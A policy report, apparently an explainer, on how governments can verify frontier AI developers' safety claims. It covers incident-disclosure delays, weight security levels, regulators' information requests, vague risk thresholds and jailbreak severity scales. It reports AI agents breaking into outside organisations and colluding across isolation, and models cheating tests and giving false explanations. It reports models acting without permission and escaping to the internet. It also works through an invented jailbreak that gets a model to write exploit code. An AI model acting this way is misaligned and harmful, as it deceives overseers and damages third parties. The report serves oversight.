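METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, so it does not directly contradict what Anthropic wrote about Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz argues that the two models are close enough in ability for the estimate to be relevant anyway. Either way, a government that reads only the card for Mythos 5.2 is reading about an older model than the one Anthropic's researchers are using.

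OpenAI has reported that a model reached a similar threshold, but only for a model it was about to release. The company described GPT-6.2 Astra as its "first externally released model" to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The wording leaves open whether an internal model reached that level earlier.

The July attack on Hugging Face showed that a model can do damage without reaching a customer. According to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, an internal OpenAI research model played the main role, and the company had not intended to release it. OpenAI has since said that it protects internal use of Astra by encrypting saved copies, monitoring all work in which the model uses tools, and requiring the model to pass alignment tests before staff can use it widely. These are substantial measures, but OpenAI designed them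 and reports on them itself.

### What staff told Axios in November

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Both companies had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). Some staff thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The companies were also discussing a compromise of keeping future frontier models for internal use.

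The sources described two technical problems. First, the companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating. Second, researchers check on models by reading their written reasoning, but the newest models show less of it and sometimes give false explanations. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that in some tests, controlling the models had become difficult or even impossible.

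Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that its responsibility begins in training. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Six days earlier, it had written that it now requires stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended. Some employees also feared executives would put profit before safety, and the companies' reported replies do not directly address that fear.

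Two dozen sources are a lot for a report of this kind, and OpenAI's own tests support part of the report. OpenAI says in the Astra card that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. The more alarming claim, that staff sometimes cannot control unreleased models, is harder to assess because the public accounts do not identify the models, describe what happened in the tests, or specify how often it happened and what protections were in place.

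The staff also differ in their views. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for regulating the pace of development. They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but did not call for a pause at that point.

Keeping the strongest models internal would reduce the number of people who could misuse them, but fewer outsiders could examine them, and reviews tied to a release might never happen. A system card normally comes with a product, so a model that is never released as a product may not get one.

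A company can still report on a model it holds back. In September, OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said this was because the model did not always tell users the truth about its work and sometimes carried out tasks or called on outside services without their permission, according to am730's *新一代AI模型「欺騙」傾向過高 OpenAI煞停發布*. Jain's account gave officials a useful warning about an unreleased model, but less detail than a full card would.

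### When victims and governments learn of an incident

The table covers five incidents in 2026 in which a model caused harm outside the company that developed it. It shows when the harm happened, when the developer noticed, when the developer told the victim or the affected government, and when the public found out. "Unknown" means only that the date is not established, and is not evidence that anyone concealed it.

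| Incident | Event | Discovery by the developer | Notice to the victim or government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare data portal | 18 June | Unknown | 10 September | By 29 September |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Unknown, but Hugging Face knew of the attack by 16 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
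| Incident in a Google test | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI system gains limited internet access during training | 20 September | 20 September | Unknown | By 25 September |

Australia did not learn of the intrusion into its Medicare portal for 84 days. OpenAI later said that agents had got into four Australian government sites, and admitted that it should have told the government before finishing its investigation. At least part of the delay therefore came after the company knew something was wrong. Without the date of discovery, outsiders cannot tell how long OpenAI held the information. During the delay, Australian officials may have lost the chance to look for other intrusions while the evidence was fresh.

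Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first public account of the attack. Four days later, and a week after the attack ended, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Until then, it could not have warned anyone that they were involved. METR later reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

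Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured tests. In one case, according to the Anadolu Agency, Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The earliest test took place in April, 91 to 120 days before the public disclosure. That is longer than Australia's wait, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic may have told the three organisations well before it told the public.

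OpenAI disclosed the September incident much faster. A configuration mistake let one of its internal systems reach the internet on 20 September, and the company had made the incident public by 25 September. It paused training and testing of its most capable models the day the incident happened, and resumed on 1 October. Monitoring added after the Hugging Face attack may have helped OpenAI notice the incident sooner. The company had also become used to disclosing such incidents, and the limited internet access left it with much less to investigate than a breach of several government sites.

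### Why information goes missing

Developers leave some details out of their reports to protect people. During its tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, and OpenAI withheld the product names while the makers worked on repairs. OpenAI also withheld its detailed biological scenarios, which could help an attacker. In such cases, an official can ask whether anyone independent has seen the missing material, as OpenAI's outside reviewers had seen the scenarios. Safety is a weak reason for leaving out the date a company discovered an incident, because that date would be of little use to an attacker.

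Commercial secrecy is a more likely reason for silence about internal models. A company that revealed how much its best model speeds up research would show competitors what they could achieve. This argument rests on incentives and doesn't prove why any particular company stayed silent. Companies do talk about unreleased models to announce achievements. Business Today mentions an Anthropic model that reportedly helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, and an OpenAI model that helped produce hundreds of other proofs. Officials can learn from such announcements that a powerful model exists, but not how well the company controls it.

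Some results are missing from reports because testers ran out of time, not because the developer withheld them. The UK AI Security Institute had limited time with Astra before release and could not finish testing how well monitors would catch misconduct when the model worked as an agent. OpenAI included that limitation in its card. Haste may also explain OpenAI's wrongly configured health tests, though they may have been an ordinary mistake.

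Legal risk is the hardest reason for outsiders to assess. A company whose agent has entered a government system without permission may face claims or an investigation, and its lawyers may tell it to say little until the facts are clear. OpenAI may have finished investigating before it told Australia because of such advice, or because it wanted to avoid giving a government wrong information. In the apology, as am730 reports it, OpenAI does not say which reason mattered.

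Companies can prevent most of these delays by sending a short first notice and correcting it later. That would not have helped in the week before OpenAI discovered the link between its agents and the Hugging Face attack. A legal reporting deadline would have done little to shorten that delay either if, as is usual, it ran only from the time the company discovered the incident.

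## Why is a developer's security hard to check from outside?

A reporting deadline doesn't help if the developer never notices the theft. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may carry on as before while someone else runs the model without its filters. Governments therefore want to know how good the defences are before a theft happens. They mostly have only the developer's word, and even an honest developer may struggle to prove that its defences would hold.

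### What a thief would want

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), focuses on the weights because they embody all the data, computing and research that went into training. Thieves who have the weights need only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its basic structure, which they may be able to work out from the weights.

Frontier model weights take up terabytes, so a company can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the place where it stores them. At one megabyte a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

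Training methods are harder to guard because no single file contains them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes them as spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learnt how its researchers design models, according to Delaney and Acharya. An inspector who checks access to files still can't check what former employees remember.

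Companies also have to secure the AI agents they use internally and guard against those agents. Many agents can reach the company's code and training systems. Delaney and Acharya warn that a compromised agent could copy itself to an outside server or plant hidden biases in its successors. An agent with an employee's permissions is in effect another insider, and a company may run thousands of such agents.

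### RAND's five security levels

RAND consulted more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with guns. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and described the level of security needed against each class. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
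|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort or looking for any easy target | Weights kept only on servers, records of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and the company's own staff | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying difficult; tests by an elite outside team that can see the code; two independent layers of defence |
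| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users, protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

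The last two levels differ in how much effort a state puts into an operation. A leading state can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but it gives only a handful top priority, with a dedicated team and tools built for a single target.

In a 2024 report, RAND judged Security Level 5 (SL5) impossible to achieve. It expected companies to need help from national security agencies, as well as equipment that nobody had yet developed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since set out 43 requirements for part of the level, beginning with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to plan. Its target is to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND report's first-named author, Sella Nevo, proposes a national effort to get there.

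RAND's experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed substantially about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others said no system could ever seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Two inspectors with these opposing views could agree on every fact about a company's security and still disagree about whether its weights were safe from China.

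### What developers say about their own security

Google used RAND's scale in a 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5. Delaney and Acharya quote the card's claim that the model had "been aligned with RAND SL2".

Google's claim to be "aligned with" SL2 is fairly modest. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a company at that level, or states making a serious attempt. Google may have better security than it claimed, since a cautious company would state the level it was sure of. "Aligned with" could mean that Google had every SL2 measure in place, or that it had reached similar protection in its own way, which RAND accepts as reasonable. Delaney and Acharya cite no outside check of the claim, and thought it impossible to say exactly which level any frontier company had reached.

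Companies may instead list some of their measures. OpenAI, for example, has said that it encrypts saved copies of GPT-6 Astra and monitors staff use of the model's tools. A list is more concrete than a level, but an official cannot learn from it which attackers the measures would stop or what the company left out.

A company can also miss a security level because of one careless practice. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety group FAR.AI, a specialist said that weights sometimes still end up on researchers' laptops. She did not name the companies. SL2 requires weights to stay on servers, so one such laptop would put a company below SL2 however secure its data centre was.

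### Why an outsider cannot simply look

Companies have a good reason to keep some of this secret. An attacker could use a full description of a company's defences to work out where to start, and RAND's SL4 measures include marking which details of the weight security system are sensitive. A company that took security more seriously might therefore publish less. But secrecy about how the defences work is much easier to justify than secrecy about when an outside team last tested them and how long it spent, because an attacker would gain little from knowing when a test took place or how long it lasted.

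Certification lets a company show its security evidence to an auditor and make only the result public. ISO 27001, a common certificate, shows that a company runs a recognised system for managing information security, but not that the system would defeat a foreign intelligence agency. RAND treats official standards as one part of a larger set of defences. Its SL4 list includes FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services, alongside dozens of other measures, and a company could meet that standard without having any of the others.

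Penetration tests, in which a company pays outsiders to try to break in, measure security more directly. Companies usually keep the reports confidential because a good report describes ways to break in. Even with the full report, a reader has to know what the testers were allowed to do. At SL3, RAND recommends a well-funded elite team that has access to the design and code and also tests what an insider could do. If a weaker team spends a week attacking the company's website and fails, the weights could still be easy to steal.

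The testers also have to look in the right places. RAND points out that one extra, less secure copy of the weights can undo an otherwise comprehensive defence. Attackers may also begin outside the company's offices. The breach at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee's copy still had it.

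A company's truthful statement that it knows of no theft is weak evidence that none has happened, because a capable state would try to leave no sign. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has already copied a model's weights, and a 25% chance that the company would have noticed such a theft. If the inspector learns that the company has noticed nothing, the estimated chance of theft should fall only to about 16%.

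Even a thorough inspection goes out of date quickly. RAND counted almost 30,000 critical software flaws reported over a decade, or about eight a day. Most would not affect a given company, but an annual audit cannot show how fast the company fixes the ones that do.

Attackers are also improving. RAND assigned attacks to its five classes of attacker based on what each class could do in 2024, and warned that these abilities might change substantially. GPT-6 Astra's takeover of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network suggests that AI models may already be changing them, though a real company would be harder to break into. If criminals can rent skills that once required a state's budget, a company could keep every SL3 measure in place and still lose the protection SL3 is supposed to provide.

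### What the EU asked

The EU AI Office sent developers its first binding questions in August 2026, the same month it gained its enforcement powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August, but the press had already reported the requests by then.

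The fullest account of the security questions comes from an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their computers and buildings, and how they stop humans or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside security advice, and how they monitor the use of models after release.

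It is unclear how many developers had to answer these questions. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed sending requests to more than 30 companies, but Euractiv and Mondaq say this number refers to separate questions about copyright. The security questions went to only some developers of the most advanced models, because the Commission was already in close contact with others.

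Mondaq describes the Commission's requests as legally binding, but the letters were titled "Simple request for information", and Euractiv explains that a company that failed to reply would receive another request before it risked a fine. A company that does reply can be fined for a misleading answer, so it has a reason to be accurate. That reason is weaker when the question is how well a defence would work, because an optimistic opinion is hard to prove false.

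The news site Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing the companies' replies by 11 October. The Commission had not named them, and a request does not imply that a company has broken the law. Three days later, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the AI Office wrote to the two companies after their agents had broken into outside organisations and it had found the documents they volunteered insufficient.

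None of these accounts includes the content of a reply, so outsiders do not know whether the companies described their defences in general terms or handed over test reports. A company might also argue that it does not have to answer some of the questions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubts about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing, and the same doubts could apply to the security of models never put on the EU market.

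The Commission will also need people who can judge the answers. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety, a field much broader than protecting computers from spies. The EU's cybersecurity agency gives the Commission some support. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, so that it does not have to rely only on what developers tell it. Tests there could show a good deal about what a model can do, but they would not show how well its developer protects the weights on its own systems.

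### What Washington asked

The US government has offered to help companies with security without requiring them to describe their own security measures. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the military, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may cover threat intelligence, staff vetting, security research, joint attack exercises and the protection of data centres.

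This could produce better evidence than the EU's letters. Government hackers who attack a company's systems with its permission learn things they couldn't learn from written answers, and background checks by an intelligence agency may turn up foreign contacts that an employer would miss. CSET adds that agencies can share what they know about running secure facilities even when the intelligence behind it is too sensitive to disclose.

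But a company with poor security can choose not to join, and may have the most reason to stay out. The memorandum does not require agencies to publish the names of participating companies or the results of the exercises. Congress could ask for this information, since the Congressional Research Service noted in July that Congress may oversee this work.

The memorandum also required the agencies to write baseline security practices within the same 120 days, along with standard methods for testing AI systems, including highly secure ones. These are for the government's own national security systems, and agencies may classify some of the test methods. An outside inspector could still check a developer against a published baseline, but only officials with clearance could use a classified method.

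### An example: protection against criminals and insiders

Suppose a developer says its model weights are safe from criminal syndicates and from its own staff, which is roughly SL3. The table shows the evidence an inspector would need to check this claim and where that evidence would probably be. "On request" means that the AI Office could ask for the evidence under the AI Act if the model is on the EU market. A private inspector would need the company's consent.

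| Evidence | Why the inspector needs it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The claim and the attackers it covers | To know what to test | Published |
| A list of every copy of the weights, including backups and research copies | A thief will look for the least protected copy | On request |
| The people and AI agents who can reach the weights | Each is someone to bribe or impersonate, or an agent that could go wrong | On request |
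| The design and code of the software between staff and the weights | To see whether staff can use the model without being able to copy it | On request, perhaps only at the company's offices |
| The outside attack team's full report, with its instructions, budget and time | To see how hard the team tried and what it left out | On request |
| Access records and investigations of past alarms | To see whether staff notice unusual copying and act on it | On request, if the company kept them |
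| Past breaches | To see which defences have already failed | Partly published; the rest on request |
| An agreed pass mark for SL3 | To turn the findings into a verdict | Not known to exist |
| Proof that nobody has already copied the weights | To rule out a theft that the company missed | Not known to exist |

Suppose the developer produces an ISO 27001 certificate and a report that a respected attack team failed to reach the weights. The inspector reads the team's instructions and finds that it spent three weeks attacking the servers that answer customers. The inspector then sees from the list of copies that a second set of weights is on a research system, where 300 employees can open the files directly. Nobody had asked the team to test that system. The company does not meet SL3 while that copy is there, because any of the 300 could take the model, as could a criminal who stole one of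 their passwords and got past the other login checks.

The company then deletes the second copy, requires researchers to use software that prevents direct copying, and pays the team to try again with an employee's permissions. The team fails, so the inspector can now report that the company has the main SL3 measures and that skilled attackers couldn't defeat them in the time they had. The inspector still has to decide whether that is enough. RAND offers its levels as a guide for security teams and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

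If the developer claimed protection against states instead, the same attack team would probably not be good enough. RAND's SL4 measures call for testers with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. The inspector might have to ask an intelligence agency for help, and the agency may not want to use its best methods where a private company can watch.

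## Why are safety requirements so often left undefined?

To enforce a safety requirement, an official has to know what to measure, which test to use, what result counts as a failure and who decides. Most published thresholds for frontier AI specify only one or two of these and leave the rest to the company that built the model.

### The wording of the thresholds

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two general thresholds, which are quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). A High model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and a Critical model could "introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or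 grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but OpenAI gives no figure for "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds, covering known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on, and the automation of research. None covers cyberattacks, although a cyber jailbreak led the US government to restrict two Anthropic models in June. The threshold for new weapons applies to a model that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" now needed to develop them. Anthropic describes in unusual detail the case it has in mind, in which a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs would otherwise have to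 recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists to develop a weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. But it names no test that would show a model can replace such a specialist.

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its AI safety framework in September 2025. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours in identified high stakes contexts". The definition doesn't include a measure of how large a change must be to count as substantial.

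The EU's Code of Practice lists cyber offence among the risks that companies must assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the Code's wording closely and gives "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" as one form of that risk. Under the Code, companies must divide each risk into measurable tiers, but each company chooses the measure and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

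California's SB 53 addresses a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act is now similar, but the version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", without specifying which risks would be reasonable.

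| Threshold | Measurable quantity | Named test | Pass mark | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High and Critical | Size of the harm | None in the definition | None | OpenAI's leaders |
| Anthropic: new chemical or biological weapons | None, though it describes the expert whom the model would replace | None | None | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy |
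| Anthropic: automated research | Pace of AI progress | None | Double the normal pace | The same two people |
| Google DeepMind: harmful manipulation | None | None in the definition | None | Google |
| EU Code of Practice | The company picks one | The company picks one | The company sets it | The company, but the AI Office can challenge it |
| California, SB 53 | Deaths, injuries and property damage | None | None for probability | The developer, then a court if the attorney general sues |
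| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California | None | None for probability | The developer, then a court if the state sues |

When definitions of harm include numbers, the numbers differ widely. A model that could help someone kill 500 people might pose a catastrophic risk under California's definition without meeting OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anthropic's comparison to COVID-19, from which countries have reported more than seven million deaths, sets a far higher level still. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses statutory definitions such as California's in separate documents.

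Officials can count deaths after an incident, but before a release they must judge how likely those deaths are. None of these definitions gives a probability, so one lawyer could read "material" as one chance in a hundred and another as one in a million.

OpenAI also decides which dangers get a threshold. It tracks a capability closely only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Requiring a danger to be measurable keeps the list practical, but a serious danger that nobody knows how to measure may get no threshold.

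### Training compute as a substitute

Several laws set a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model instead of defining what makes a model dangerous. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's threshold is 10²⁶. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters in the model times the number of word fragments in its training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold but below California's.

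A limit on training compute is easy to apply. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that a company can measure its training compute and knows the figure before training begins, and that compute requires expensive hardware. Two engineers given the same records should get roughly the same answer, whereas no one can promise that they would agree on what counts as a "material risk".

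But De Mooy calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". Officials can use the compute limit to decide which companies should file reports or run tests, though it doesn't show whether a model can design a virus. Even a weak model can cross the limit if its training run wastes compute.

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to train an equally capable model. In one illustration, Anthropic assumes that training becomes three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below even the European threshold. A regulator could adjust the count for efficiency gains, but it would have to estimate them, and companies would dispute the estimate.

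De Mooy notes that training after the main run, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards), can change what a model is able to do while adding little compute. California counts this later training towards its compute limit, but a much more capable model may still fall under the limit. Distilling a large model into a small one has a similar effect. The limit also doesn't cover compute spent when a model is used, such as the compute behind GPT-6 Astra's long attacks on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network.

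### How Anthropic's promises changed

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It also set numbers for its own testing, including repeating evaluations every three months and keeping a sixfold buffer in computing power between the models it tested and a dangerous level.

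Anthropic later changed some of those numbers. In October 2024, it admitted in its public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) that its latest evaluations had been three days late. More seriously, it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence. It dropped the buffer and lengthened the interval between evaluations. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold.

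In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both limited to models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have good protections, it must match those protections. Anthropic says it may still pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider it.

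The argument about competitors is reasonable, since a pause by one company might not reduce the total risk. But an outsider could have checked the old promise by comparing the model with its protections. Checking the new one also requires knowing how far rivals have got with unreleased models. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

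Anthropic reworded its capability thresholds three times between 2 April and 8 July 2026. It revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons on 26 May, two weeks before releasing Mythos 5, which it found harder to judge against that threshold than earlier models. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. The timing doesn't prove a motive, but the change means nobody can compare Mythos 5 with earlier models just by checking whether each crossed the threshold.

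The other two changes concerned automated research. Anthropic would consider that threshold crossed if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in pace and automation was plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means two years' normal progress in one year, so making researchers twice as productive might not be enough. The July revision also made clear that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if other factors slowed research by as much as AI sped it up, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

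This threshold includes a number, but Anthropic still has to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without help from AI. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, it said that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

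Anthropic's policy also requires a full external review of a risk report if the report covers a model over the same research threshold and the public version omits important information. Anthropic decides whether the model is over the threshold, and the company's leaders or its oversight bodies decide whether the omissions matter. One of those bodies, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can also demand a review at any time, which offers some protection against Anthropic judging in its own favour.

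### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra show how much can depend on the standard of proof. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, a conclusion it had reached the night before from several days of test results and expert opinion. On 18 August, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold, and on 1 September it announced that Astra had met it.

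Each statement makes a stronger claim than the one before. A company may fail to rule out a danger because the model is strong or because the tests are poor, but it needs positive evidence to declare that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber ability includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems "without human intervention". The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", so no particular result on Astra would automatically have triggered the next statement.

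*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the lower High threshold depends on a model automating cyber operations. It would be unclear whether a model met the threshold if it made human hackers far more effective without automating their work.

Acting on "cannot rule out" is the cautious choice, because the framework requires protections during development once a model is Critical. If OpenAI had waited for firm evidence, staff might have worked with Astra for another 25 days without those protections. But a rule that applies whenever a company can't rule something out depends on how certain the company wants to be. Meanwhile, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework by 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

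### Scoring a jailbreak

The severity scale that Anthropic began drafting after the dispute over Fable 5 would at least let companies and governments describe jailbreaks in the same terms. Anthropic outlined four criteria on 30 June and published a fuller draft in July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

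The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published its own version in November. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two versions strikingly similar but reports no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the Forum's. The Forum scores each criterion from 0 to 3 and adds the scores to get a rating from low to critical. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

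| Anthropic's term (the Forum's term) | Score of 0 in the Forum's version | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (same) | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Breadth (capability scope) | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation (ease of deployment) | An expert has to steer it throughout | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
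| Discoverability (ease of discovery) | Takes great expense, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain is the most important criterion in Anthropic's draft. If a jailbreak scores 0 on it, the assessment ends and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Otherwise, the total score from the four criteria sets the minimum level. Assessors can raise that level, for example if the developer can't fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it.

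To see where assessors could differ, suppose a researcher finds that a model will write attack code if it believes it is marking a student's homework. The trick makes the model find flaws in web server software and write code to exploit them. It takes 20 carefully worded messages, which the researcher has put into a script. She has told only the developer, but people have posted similar tricks online. Two competent assessors might score this invented case as follows:

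| Criterion | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1: a downloadable model can do most of this more slowly | 2: it would save a skilled attacker a week |
| Breadth | 1: all the work concerns web servers | 3: finding flaws and writing attack code are unrelated tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1: the messages took an expert to write | 3: a novice could run the script |
| Discoverability | 1: it took the researcher two weeks to find | 2: close variants are public |
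| Total out of 12 | 4 | 10 |

Both assessors read the scale correctly, but they disagree about what to compare the model with and whether to judge the original trick or the finished script. More worked examples could settle the question of the script, but the choice of comparison is harder to settle. A third assessor who thought the downloadable model was just as good would score the capability gain as 0, which would put the jailbreak at the bottom of the scale under Anthropic's draft.

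Anthropic's examples show how the score changes over time. In them, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, before other tools could find it, this would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour would score 0. Scoring this way makes sense for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, but it also means a company that releases a powerful model with weak safeguards lowers the score of similar jailbreaks in everyone else's models.

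The scale also favours one side of the June dispute because it starts with capability gain. This builds in Anthropic's focus on the risk a model adds, rather than the officials' focus on how dangerous the model's abilities are. Governments might still have good reasons to adopt the scale, but they would be adopting a policy position along with its terms.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a rival method from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, has no term for capability gain. It gives 25% of the weight to the share of AI companies affected, 15% to the share of models, 30% to how many other subjects the trick works on, and 30% to how well the answers match what the attacker wanted. If the homework trick worked on one company's model out of five companies and ten models, transferred to no other subject and produced answers rated at 80%, it would score:

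10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 3.05 out of 10

Under this method, a trick that revealed only textbook facts could score as highly as one that revealed a new weapon. The method is more useful for finding weaknesses that many companies share than for deciding whether to restrict a model.

A severity rating also doesn't determine how a government should respond. Anthropic has promised to start deploying protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, recommended in June that the US government adopt a set process for judging severity and choosing a response to match.

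### The case for leaving standards open

Developers have good reasons not to write every test into a policy or law. Anthropic found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. A fixed test can miss a new danger or flag an ability that turns out to be harmless. Anthropic had originally planned stronger protections for models that reached a set level of ability to copy themselves and act independently, but in 2024 it decided that this level did not justify them.

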